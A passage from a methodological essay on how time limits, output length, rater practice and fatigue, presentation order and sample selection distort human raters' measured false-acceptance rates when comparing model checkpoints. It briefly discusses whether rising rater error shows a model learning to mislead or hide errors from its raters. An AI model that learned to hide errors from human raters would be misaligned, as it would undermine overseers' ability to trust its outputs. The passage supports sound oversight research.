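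### How a deadline cuts checking short

People who answer faster tend to make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews the research, which goes back to a 1911 experiment on judging which of two lines is longer. The leading explanation is that people gather evidence gradually until they have enough to answer, and settle for less when they are in a hurry. A rival explanation is that people in a hurry mix careful answers with pure guesses, but in one experiment accuracy still varied with response time after the researcher had excluded the likely guesses.

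As a simple model, suppose each wrong output contains one error, and a rater who hasn't yet found it has the same chance of finding it in each minute. The chance of missing the error after t minutes is then exp(−t/τ), where τ is the average time the rater would need to find it without a limit. A rater who finds no error approves the output. If outputs become twice as long but still contain one error each, τ doubles.

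| Time limit | FAR, τ = 3 minutes | FAR, outputs twice as long (τ = 6) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 72% | 85% | 13 points |
| 3 minutes | 37% | 61% | 24 points |
| 10 minutes | 4% | 19% | 15 points |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 1% | 1 point |

With a 3-minute limit, the FAR rises by 24 points even though the outputs are no more deceptive per line. The increase is largest for limits of about 4 minutes. With a much shorter limit, raters miss most errors in both sets of outputs, and with a much longer one they miss almost none.

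The effect of length can be even larger if raters read from start to finish at a steady speed. A rater who needs 3 minutes to read the short outputs would catch every error in them, but get only halfway through the long ones and miss half their errors.

Longer outputs under the same limit also lower d′, much as careless verdicts do. Suppose the rater also rejects, out of general suspicion, 10% of the outputs in which they found no error. With the 3-minute limit, their FRR is 10% for both lengths, but with the longer outputs their FAR rises from 33% to 55% and their d′ falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Other raters might reject anything they haven't finished reading. The limit would then raise their FRR instead of their FAR, and lower the gap.

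### Timed and untimed answers to the same questions

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had people answer the same questions with and without a time limit. The questions came from their dataset *QuALITY*, which has multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Workers from one pool of 45 did both tasks. In the timed task, they read the question and its four options at leisure, then had 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more to answer. In the untimed task, they read the whole text and answered 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, while individual workers were right 48.2% of the time with the limit and 91.2% without it.

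The untimed accuracy figure is somewhat inflated because the gold labels came from a majority vote of the untimed workers and the question's writer. However, when three new workers answered each of 367 questions without a time limit, their majority answer matched the gold label 93.5% of the time. The questions also tend to make the effect of time look large, because writers earned a bonus for each question that most timed workers got wrong and most untimed workers got right. Accuracy under the 45-second limit rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because workers found better ways to search.

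Pang and colleagues also used the timed answers to define a hard subset. Five timed workers answered each question, and the subset contains the questions that most of them got wrong, 49.9% of the 6,737. "Hard" here means hard to answer in 45 seconds, and the new untimed workers still got 89.1% of the hard questions right, compared with 97.0% of the others. The label is also noisy because it rests on only five answers per question. If timed workers had a 48.2% chance of being right on every question, about 53% of questions would have counted as hard by luck alone. A study that uses only the hard subset will tend to select questions on which the time limit lowers accuracy most.

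A smaller change in the time limit made almost no difference in a related study. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people to answer QuALITY questions reduced to two options. Everyone could see the text, and some also saw excerpts from it or written arguments for each option. In a pilot, the limit was 60 seconds in the first round, 60 or 90 in the second, and 90 or 120 in the third. Accuracy rose only slightly from 60 to 90 seconds and fell slightly from 90 to 120.

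The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare very different amounts of time. Reading a 5,000-word text takes 20 minutes at 250 words a minute, so an extra 30 seconds covers 2.5% of it. In the model above, a τ of 20 minutes would give a 95% chance of missing the relevant passage after 60 seconds, 93% after 90 seconds and 8% after 50 minutes. The same model could therefore fit both results.

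The time limit also affected few answers in the main debate study, which gave people 90 seconds. Median times were 54 to 69 seconds, depending on what people saw. Pay may have mattered more than the time limit, because people earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, and those who took longer answered fewer questions per hour.

### What people do with more time

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested a longer task on 393 people. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents about a water pollution case and write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. Some could ask a chatbot about the documents, either throughout or for part of the time. Afterwards, everyone rated the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of each document and judged eight factual statements.

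| Measure | No chatbot, 10 → 30 minutes | Chatbot throughout, 10 → 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings of documents | 36.9% → 45.3% | 34.1% → 39.5% |
| Correct ratings of trustworthiness only | 35.3% → 44.3% | 28.3% → 34.0% |
| Correct judgements of factual statements | 50.0% → 57.9% | 50.3% → 59.4% |
| Essay score | 2.8 → 5.8 | 3.5 → 4.7 |

Across all groups, time had a clear but modest effect on the document ratings (F(1,381) = 23.29, p < 0.001). It accounted for about 6% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial eta squared of about 0.06), compared with about 13% for the essays. Even with 30 minutes, people rated more than half of the document characteristics wrongly, so lack of time was not their only problem.

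The essays improved much less with extra time when people had the chatbot from the start. Those people added almost no arguments beyond the chatbot's own, while people who started alone added about two. Raters also start from a model's reasoning, so they may not use extra time to check it independently. But the comparison is loose because these people were writing essays rather than approving outputs. The document ratings also counted unread documents as wrong, so some of the improvement may come from reading more documents rather than judging them better.

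Judging whether headlines are true is closer to a rater's task. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022), 760 people each judged 32 headlines, half of them false. Accuracy was 72.7% without a time limit and 69.6% with a 6-second limit. Time pressure made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones but did not clearly change their tendency to call headlines true. The limit was mild, because people in a pilot without one took a median of 6.9 seconds.

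Sultan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bago and others in which people first answered within 7 seconds and then reconsidered without a time limit. Reconsidering made people believe fewer false headlines but not more true ones. The simple model predicts this, because raters with extra time can find errors in wrong outputs but have none to find in correct ones. In Sultan and colleagues' own experiment, however, the time limit reduced accuracy on both kinds of headline. The designs differ in that Bago's participants also did a distracting task while giving their first answers and then revised those answers.

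### Longer outputs

Solution length and time pressure can jointly affect measured error when researchers compare checkpoints. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They reliably distinguished correct from incorrect solutions by the untrained model, but became noticeably less accurate and slower with solutions from checkpoints after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps.

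The solutions had become longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and later ones were largely unintelligible. With a single 45-second limit, the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of confusing writing. But it does show that raters' accuracy can fall even when training never rewards a model for convincing anyone. So a rise in rater error after training on human approval doesn't by itself show that the model learned to mislead people.

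Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked at length directly. They asked 24 people whether each of 15 chatbot answers to reasoning questions was correct. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and seven contained a planted error. The estimated error rates were:

| Length of answer | FAR (95% interval) | FRR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% (58–87%) | 29% (15–47%) |
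| Medium | 46% (29–64%) | 19% (12–28%) |
| Long | 69% (51–83%) | 21% (7–46%) |

People missed the fewest errors in medium-length answers, whereas the simple model predicts that the FAR rises steadily with length. The experiment is a weak test of that prediction. It used only seven wrong answers across three lengths, so the results may depend on which questions happened to have medium-length answers. Every error was also in the conclusion, so longer answers did not make the errors harder to locate. Even the longest answer takes little more than half a minute to read at 250 words a minute. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of length and reading time.

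Length can also persuade people directly. In the debate study, Parrish and colleagues found that every 10 extra words in an argument made people about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so the effect was not due to better arguments being longer. If raters respond to model outputs the same way, they could approve a wrong output because it is longer, even when they have time to finish reading it.

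### Is a time limit a flaw?

A time limit is appropriate if it matches the pace of the raters who supply the training data. If those raters spend 3 minutes on each output, a study that gave its raters an hour would underestimate the error rate in the training data. Errors caused by haste also harm training. If raters approve long, wrong outputs because they don't have time to finish checking them, the reward model may learn to favour length, and later checkpoints may produce even longer outputs.

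The result is misleading if people read it as a limit of human ability. In the model above, raters who approve 61% of the long wrong outputs after 3 minutes would approve only 19% after 10. Workers in the QuALITY study improved from 48.2% to 91.2% accuracy when they had time to read the text. More time or shorter outputs would fix errors caused by haste, but errors that remain after an hour of checking may require better tools or more expert raters.

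Researchers who defend a limit as realistic should therefore report how long the training raters took on outputs of each length, not just the average, because raters without a strict deadline may spend longer on longer outputs. If they spent 3 minutes on the short outputs and 6 on the long ones, they would miss 37% of the errors in both. A study with a fixed 3-minute limit would then show the FAR rising with output length, even though it didn't in training.

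### Several limits on the same outputs

Researchers can estimate how much of the error comes from the time limit by randomly assigning different raters to judge the same outputs under different limits. Heitz recommends varying the time pressure because results from a single setting don't separate the difficulty of the task from how carefully people choose to work.

Suppose the FAR at a 3-minute limit rises from 37% at checkpoint A to 61% at checkpoint B. This could happen because the outputs from B are twice as long, or because they are the same length but 38% of the wrong ones contain errors that raters can't recognise however long they look.

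| Time limit | FAR at A | FAR at B, outputs twice as long | FAR at B, 38% of errors unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 72% | 85% | 82% |
| 3 minutes | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| 10 minutes | 4% | 19% | 40% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 1% | 38% |

Both explanations predict the same FAR at 3 minutes and nearly the same at 1 minute, but their predictions differ widely at 10 and 30 minutes. A study should therefore include at least one time limit long enough for most raters to finish. This design can't identify every cause, because an error may take a long time to find even in a short output.

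*Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, for example, compared five time limits, from 10 down to 2 seconds, for judging whether two faces belonged to the same person. At 2 seconds, accuracy fell to 58% for pairs of different people but seemed unaffected for pairs of the same person. The difference between these two results was not quite significant (p = 0.06), so the limit may have affected both kinds of pair.

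### Logged times and unfinished judgements

Recording how long each judgement takes is easy and shows how often raters reach the limit. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, people exceeded a 1-second target on a quarter of trials, and their accuracy was worst with that target. They rarely exceeded targets of 2 or 4 seconds. If raters reach the limit on 10% of outputs from one checkpoint and 50% from another, the limit could plausibly explain a change in the error rate. If they almost never reach it, a longer limit will probably make little difference unless the pay or instructions also change.

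Logged times can't replace an experiment with several time limits. Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between people's average time per question and their accuracy, but this doesn't show that extra time is useless. Slower people may be more careful or may find the task harder. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains that people choose different balances between speed and accuracy, so neither measure alone indicates ability.

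Researchers also need to state how they count unfinished judgements. Pang et al. and Parrish et al. counted missing answers as wrong, while Sultan et al. dropped answers that came after the limit. Suppose raters approve 40 of 100 wrong outputs, reject 40 and run out of time on 20. The FAR is 60% if researchers count the unfinished judgements as errors, 50% if they drop them and 40% if they count them as rejections.

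### Adjusting for length

The simplest adjustment is to scale the time limit with the length of the output. In the model above, giving raters 6 minutes for outputs that are twice as long brings the FAR back to 37%. Researchers can also adjust the results afterwards by rearranging the model's formula:

τ = −t / ln(FAR)

Suppose the FAR at 3 minutes is 37% for outputs of 100 lines and 75% for outputs of 200 lines. The corresponding values of τ are 3 and 10.4 minutes. Doubling the length would by itself raise τ to only 6 minutes, so the errors in the longer outputs also take more time to find per line. This calculation depends on the exponential model, which researchers should check with more than one time limit.

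A more flexible approach is to add length to the logistic model from the previous section. This works only if the two checkpoints produce some outputs of similar length. If every output from the later checkpoint is longer than every output from the earlier one, the data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the checkpoint.

Training may itself have made the outputs longer, in which case adjusting for length removes part of training's effect. The unadjusted FAR, measured at a realistic pace, is the better estimate of how many errors raters miss in practice. The length-adjusted figure is more useful for testing whether the model has learned to hide its errors better in an output of a given length.

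## How do practice and fatigue distort comparisons between checkpoints?

A study of several checkpoints can take weeks, and raters can change in that time. They may improve with practice, or become careless because they are tired or bored. If they judge the checkpoints in training order, a change in the raters looks like a change in the model.

For example, suppose raters judge one checkpoint a week for three weeks. The model's errors get harder to spot, but the raters get better at spotting them:

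| | Checkpoint A, week 1 | Checkpoint B, week 2 | Checkpoint C, week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR if the raters had not changed | 30% | 34% | 38% |
| Effect of practice | 0 | −4 points | −8 points |
| Measured FAR | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A researcher would conclude that training had no effect on the FAR. Fatigue has the opposite effect to practice and raises the measured FAR. If the errors were equally easy to spot at all three checkpoints but tiredness added 4 points a week, the measured FAR would rise from 30% to 38%, and the model would seem to be learning to mislead its raters. Adding raters or outputs doesn't correct either distortion.

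Practice effects can be large. In the QuALITY study, the timed workers were much more accurate in the last round than in the first.

### The vigilance decrement

Research on fatigue in detection tasks began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a radar operator's shift, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. The observers missed more jumps after the first half hour, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback reduced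 or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention did not.

Researchers still disagree about whether tired observers lose sensitivity or raise their criterion. Most studies from the 1960s and 1970s found a higher criterion, whereas a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity usually fell too. Klein and Feltmate point out that observers may also stop looking for a while and so report neither real targets nor false ones, which is hard to distinguish from a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity. As for practice, they recount a 1961 discussion in which a researcher reported that observers caught more targets and raised fewer false alarms from one day to the next, as we would expect if their sensitivity had improved.

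Mackworth's task was harder than most rating work because an observer who looked away during a jump could not see it again, while a model's output stays on the screen. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays visible.

Breast screening is closer to rating in this respect. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women at their own pace. Over 200 cases without a break of at least 20 minutes, the share of cancers detected showed no clear change. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Most of the avoided recalls would have been false alarms, so accuracy improved. Taylor-Phillips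 and colleagues suggest that the experts searched less and demanded more evidence before recalling a woman.

The data don't rule out some loss of detection, because the 95% confidence interval, extended over 200 cases, includes a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer. The change in recalls alone would be enough to distort a comparison of checkpoints. If raters shifted in the same way, a checkpoint always shown at the end of the session would gain about 1.4 points of approval over one always shown at the start.

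### Labelling projects

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for rare cases. Over seven batches, kappa between the students fell from 0.92 to 0.60. A shift in the mix of labels could explain such a fall in Cohen's kappa, but not in the version used here, which assumes the same chance agreement for any mix. The average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4–1.5 in a training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

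The evidence from the runs is weak. If tweets with the dataset's overall mix of labels appeared in random order, the average run length would be about 1.6. The late runs are only slightly longer, and a batch with fewer positive tweets would lengthen them even if the students were fully alert.

Scheduling could explain much of the fall in agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within one minute of each other, kappa was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The average time between the first and last label was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh, near the end of the semester. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time had similar energy levels and read borderline cases in similar ways. The students might also have sat together and talked, although they reportedly worked independently.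 If so, this would have inflated the early agreement, and the later fall would be weak evidence of fatigue. Without gold labels, we can't determine whether the students became less accurate.

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, found no change in judges' choices over a session. Judges saw pairs of opinion pieces and chose the one they thought a human had written. Both writers had access to a chatbot, but only one had been warned that detection software would check the text. Judges chose the unwarned writer's piece in 45.87% of early pairs, 45.74% of middle pairs and 46.03% of late pairs.

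This is weak evidence against fatigue, because the 251 judges gave only about eight verdicts each. The task also left little room for a decline. Random guessing would give 50%, only 4 points from the rate Tabach observed, and the 95% interval for the difference between one third of the verdicts and another is about ±5 points. Every judge could therefore have been guessing by the last third without the change being statistically significant.

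In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories over a week. Their pace stayed steady, but three reported fatigue and one of them said the fatigue would have changed some answers, so a steady pace doesn't guarantee consistent judgement. In the tweet study, agreement was stable between the first two batches, when the students sped up most, and fell most after their pace had levelled off.

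These findings can all be right, because the studies cover different lengths of time and measure different things. Mackworth's observers had to stay alert for two hours with no control over the pace, the breast-screening experts chose their own pace and breaks, and Tabach's judges did only a few comparisons. The students in the tweet study worked for weeks, and their agreement could fall without any loss of accuracy. A rater may also tire within each session but improve from week to week, so an average over the whole study could show no change. None of these studies tracked raters' FAR on model outputs over several weeks, so we don't know how much practice and fatigue distort comparisons between checkpoints.

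### What raters learn from earlier outputs

Raters who get feedback learn which mistakes to look for. If they rate checkpoint A before checkpoint B, they find B's errors easier to spot than a new rater would. Withholding feedback reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because raters also learn by working through the problems.

Checkpoints often attempt the same problems, and a rater who has already solved a problem can judge a second answer to it more easily. Suppose raters approve 30% of wrong answers to new problems and 15% of wrong answers to problems they have seen before. If every rater judges checkpoint A's answers first and checkpoint B's second, the FAR appears to halve. If half of the raters start with B instead, both checkpoints have a measured FAR of 22.5%. The comparison is then fair, but 22.5% is not the correct FAR for either new or familiar problems. A better design shows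 each rater each problem only once, with some raters judging A's answer and others B's.

Raters can also learn to recognise a model's style. Someone who notices that answers with long introductions are usually wrong may start to reject them on sight, which lowers the FAR for the checkpoint that produces them. Whether this distorts the comparison depends on what the study is estimating. People who rate one model every day will learn its style, so a study of their errors should take that learning into account.

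The outputs a rater has just seen may also affect their scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one person who rated texts for subjectivity reported that seeing several highly subjective texts in a row led them to score the next ones lower. This is only one person's impression, but a mediocre output could similarly look better after a series of bad ones.

### Raters who leave midway

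The average FAR can change even if no individual rater's does. If five raters have a FAR of 20% and five have a FAR of 40%, the average is 30%. If three of the weaker raters leave before the last checkpoint, the average falls to about 26%. Screening raters before the study doesn't prevent this unless it removes everyone who would later leave. Departures can also raise the average. If raters earn a fixed amount per output, careful raters earn less per hour and may be the first to leave.

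Dropout can be severe in online studies. Tabach's judges started 315 sessions and completed 76. He compared early, middle and late verdicts by dividing each judge's own verdicts into thirds, which partly avoids the problem because mostly the same people appear in all three. However, any judge who left because of fatigue never gave the later verdicts that would have shown it.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues faced a related problem, because only experts who chose long sessions reached the 200th case. If those experts generally recalled fewer women, the recall rate would seem to fall over a session even if no expert's own rate changed. They repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length and still found the decline. A study of checkpoints can likewise include only the raters who stay throughout, but the result then applies only to such raters. Comparing their early verdicts with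 those of the raters who left shows how much the two groups differed.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that distressing work can change what raters prefer. Raters under sustained strain might come to favour replies that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally and take longer to offer advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of this in preference raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see violent and abusive material.

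Their calculation shows why a modest shift could matter. Suppose strain affects 20% of comparisons and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply in those comparisons. The overall preference for that reply rises by 20% × 15, or 3 points. If it was 50% before, the rise to 53% puts the comforting reply's Bradley–Terry score about 0.12 above the other's. In idealised training with a penalty of strength λ for departing from the original model, this difference multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by exp(0.12/λ), or about 3.3 if λ is 0.1. Adding more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

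If the hypothesis is right, raters should prefer comforting replies more strongly as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires developers' private records of what each rater saw and when. Stable preferences would count against the hypothesis, as would drift that disappeared after researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also describe an audit that outsiders could run. It uses 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and measures features such as how early a reply comforts the user. The planned pilot compares three checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available model. The pilot can test whether these measures work, but not whether strained raters caused any difference between the checkpoints, especially because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for this model. A developer might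 also have made its model comforting on purpose. The hypothesis concerns emotional support, so it doesn't predict whether the FAR would rise or fall on tasks such as programming.

### Separating changes in raters from changes in the model

The first step is to save outputs from every checkpoint before rating begins and mix them at random within each session. In the opening example, each checkpoint would then get a third of its verdicts each week, and practice would lower every measured FAR by an average of 4 points, to 26%, 30% and 34%. Each figure is too low for raters without practice, but the 8-point rise between A and C is correct. Mixing also helps keep the prevalence effect the same for every checkpoint.

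*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how random order protects a comparison. Two people labelled contrasting phrases in research papers and could mark them as annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Random order spread this shift over all the groups the paper compared. If one group had come entirely in the first batch and another in the second, the shift could have looked like a difference in writing.

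The next step is to balance the order, because random mixing can still put more of one checkpoint early in a short session. Researchers can divide the session into small blocks, each with one output from every checkpoint in random order. If they can't mix checkpoints, half of the raters can start with A and half with B. With FARs of 30% and 38% for unpractised raters and a 4-point practice effect, this gives:

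| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A: 30% | B: 34% |
| Group 2 | B: 38% | A: 26% |

The averages are 28% for A and 36% for B, so the 8-point difference is unchanged. This works only if practice on A helps with B as much as practice on B helps with A. If raters learned more from B's subtle errors and this lowered A's second-session FAR to 22%, the difference would grow to 10 points. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this problem but uses half the data. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had a similar safeguard. In one arm of the original trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders. Recalls fell over the session for both experts, so the order of the cases can't explain the decline.

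Researchers should also hide each output's source from raters by removing model names, dates and checkpoint numbers. Raters may still recognise the style. Researchers can check this afterwards by asking them to sort some outputs by source. Making the formatting uniform would hide more, but it could also remove the features that make wrong outputs convincing.

Anchor outputs are a fixed set of outputs, some correct and some wrong, that raters judge repeatedly throughout the study. They are especially useful when checkpoints can't be mixed because the later ones don't exist yet. In the opening example, the FAR on the anchors would fall from 30% to 26% and then 22%. Adding these drops of 4 and 8 points back to the measured FARs for B and C gives their true FARs, 34% and 38%. This correction assumes that practice helps raters equally on anchors and new outputs.

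Like the repeated judgements used to estimate guessing, anchors are less reliable if raters remember them or notice something new on a second reading. To avoid this, researchers can draw each session's anchors at random from a large pool and never show a rater the same one twice. They also need many anchors to detect small changes. The person whose rate of "annoying" labels jumped between batches unknowingly relabelled 80 phrases and gave 67 of them the same label as before. Even if every repeat had been in a different batch from its original, a rise of 4.4 points would have meant a net increase of only three or four "annoying" labels.

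Finally, researchers can add the order of the verdicts to the logistic model from the section on uncertainty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × B + γ × S + η × T + u + w × B + v

S is the number of sessions the rater has completed, and T is the number of outputs judged so far in the current session. A negative γ means the FAR falls with practice between sessions, and a positive η means it rises within a session, which is consistent with fatigue. For example, a γ of −0.2 lowers a FAR of 30% to about 26% after one session. Practice often helps most at the start, so a separate term for each session may fit better than a straight line. Adding a B × S term tests whether practice changes the difference between the checkpoints.

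If every rater judged A in the first session and B in the second, the model can't be used to determine whether B or S caused a change in the FAR, because the two have the same value for every verdict.

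## What happens when the outputs or the raters are not a random sample?

Mixing checkpoints and balancing their order makes a comparison fair for the outputs and raters in the study. Whether the result holds for others depends on how researchers chose the sample, which is rarely at random. They pick hard questions, plant errors, check only some of the gold labels or turn away raters who fail a test. These choices often have good practical reasons, but any of them can make the measured FAR very different from the rate in ordinary work.

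### Hard errors and obvious ones

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein tried to explain why many diagnostic tests had looked promising at first and then proved worthless in medical practice. Some studies had covered too narrow a range of ill and healthy people, and in others the interpretation of the test and the diagnosis were not independent. The second problem would also arise if the people who assign gold labels could see the raters' verdicts, because anyone inclined to agree with those verdicts would make the raters look more accurate.

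Researchers now call the effect of a narrow range "spectrum bias". *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses the term "spectrum effect" instead, because a test's performance naturally varies from one group to another. For example, a pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are very early in pregnancy.

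Matching the base rate doesn't prevent this. In that paper's simulations, 20% of people in each of two populations had the disease. The test missed 15% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people in the population where many people were close to the threshold for diagnosis. It missed only 2% and wrongly flagged 1% in the population where the ill and the healthy were further apart. A rater's FAR could differ as much between two sets of outputs that are each 20% wrong.

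Selection can raise or lower the FAR. Researchers who want a demanding test choose problems at the edge of the model's ability, where errors tend to be subtle. Others drop the outputs that experts disagree about so that their gold labels are reliable, but raters probably find those outputs hard too.

A few outputs can greatly change an estimated error rate. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models as reviewers of code for computer hardware. Six of the 120 designs labeled buggy accounted for half of all the missed bugs. Mahmud removed these six because they worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. The removal was justified, but it cut the reviewers' combined FAR from about 8% to 4%.

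### Checking mainly what raters rejected

Gold labels are expensive, so a team may ask experts to check every output that raters rejected and only spot-check the rest. This distorts the estimated error rates, a problem called verification bias. It also occurs in medicine, because doctors seldom order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal.

Take 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Raters approve 80 of the wrong outputs and 720 of the 800 correct ones. Experts then check every rejection but only a random 10% of approvals:

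| | Wrong, all | Correct, all | Wrong, checked | Correct, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters approve | 80 | 720 | 8 | 72 |
| Raters reject | 120 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| Error rate | FAR 40% | FRR 10% | FAR 6% | FRR 53% |

The raters are lenient, but the checked outputs make them look extremely strict. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a similar example with a cancer scan in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan seemed to detect 91% of cancers and clear 58% of those without cancer. After correction for verification bias, the figures were 57% and 91%.

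The correction is called inverse-probability weighting. Each checked output counts as many times as one divided by its chance of being checked. A checked approval therefore counts ten times and a checked rejection once:

FAR = (8 × 10) / (8 × 10 + 120 × 1) = 80 / 200 = 40%

The same weights restore the FRR to 10%. Begg and Greenes proposed this kind of correction for medical tests in 1983. The share of approved outputs that are wrong needs no correction here. It is 10% both among the checked approvals (8 of 80) and among all approvals (80 of 800). *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that such figures stay unbiased as long as the decision to check depends only on the test result.

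That condition fails if experts choose the approvals that look suspicious. If they found 24 wrong outputs among the 80 approvals they checked, weighting each by ten would give 240 wrong approvals and a FAR of 67%. The solution is to record what made an output suspicious, such as its length or an objection from an AI judge, and calculate the weights separately for each group, although this cannot correct for unrecorded reasons. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes this method for patients whose other symptoms influenced the decision to order a biopsy. When the decision depends on several raters' verdicts, researchers can group outputs by the pattern of verdicts, much as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does for three screening tests.

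Weighting also makes the estimate less stable. In the example, a random 80 of the 800 approvals would nearly always contain between 3 and 13 wrong ones, so the corrected FAR could range from 20% to 52%. In one study that Cronin and Vickers re-examined, a test for cervical cancer had a corrected detection rate of 100% because the researchers had found no missed cases among the patients they checked. A single missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%.

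The team in the example checked 280 outputs, including 80 approvals, and the corrected FAR has a standard error of about 8 points. Checking a random 28% of approvals and a random 28% of rejections would take the same work but include 224 approvals, which would reduce the standard error to about 5 points.

Data from OpenAI show how much the choice of approvals to check can matter. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an AI critic to point out flaws in ChatGPT's answers. They ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless"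 answers.

The two figures differ in which answers people checked and how much help they had, so neither gives the true share of wrong answers among those rated flawless. In the worked example, the FAR would be 29% if 6% of the approvals were wrong, and 62% if 24% were wrong.

### Outputs that earlier raters got wrong

A researcher who wants a hard test set may keep the outputs that fooled earlier raters. New raters will usually make fewer errors on these outputs, even if they are no more skilled.

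Suppose half of a model's 1,000 wrong outputs fool 10% of raters and the other half fool 50%, for an average FAR of 30%. The table shows what happens when new raters from the same population judge the outputs that the researcher kept:

| Rule for keeping an output | Outputs kept | Earlier raters' FAR on them | New raters' FAR on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater judged it and approved | 300 | 100% | 43% |
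| At least two of three approved | 264 | 75% | 48% |
| At least three of five approved | 254 | 69% | 49% |

This is regression to the mean. The outputs in the first row are harder than average, but 50 of the 300 come from the easy half, and the earlier raters happened to miss them. The earlier raters' verdicts on the hard outputs were also partly bad luck that new raters won't share. Using more raters to select the outputs reduces the role of luck.

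If the researcher had given the new raters an AI assistant, the fall from 100% to 43% would look like a large benefit. To measure the assistant's effect, the researcher would need a second group of new raters who judge the same outputs without it.

The opposite selection makes a test set too easy. If the researcher kept only the outputs that one earlier rater had rejected, new raters would have a FAR of 24%, below the average of 30%.

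Mahmud's benchmark includes a set of the 22 design pairs, each with a buggy and a correct version, on which at least 6 of the 12 AI reviewers made a mistake. The reviewers averaged 67% accuracy on this set and 86% on all 114 pairs. Mahmud intends the set as a challenge for future models and says it doesn't give an unbiased estimate for the models that helped select it. These models might not improve much on a second attempt, because their errors were largely systematic. When Mahmud asked three of them for five verdicts on each design, all five agreed 93–94% of the time. Different models could still score higher, since the set is tailored to the weaknesses of these 12. QuALITY's hard subset has the same selection problem with human raters.

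### Questions that both checkpoints get wrong

To compare two checkpoints fairly, researchers may use only the questions that both answered incorrectly. This controls for topic and difficulty, so if raters miss more errors at the later checkpoint, it can't be because that checkpoint failed on questions from a harder subject.

But the errors that a paired analysis leaves out, those that training removed or introduced, can account for most of a change in the FAR. In this example, checkpoint A gets 60 questions wrong and checkpoint B gets 40 wrong:

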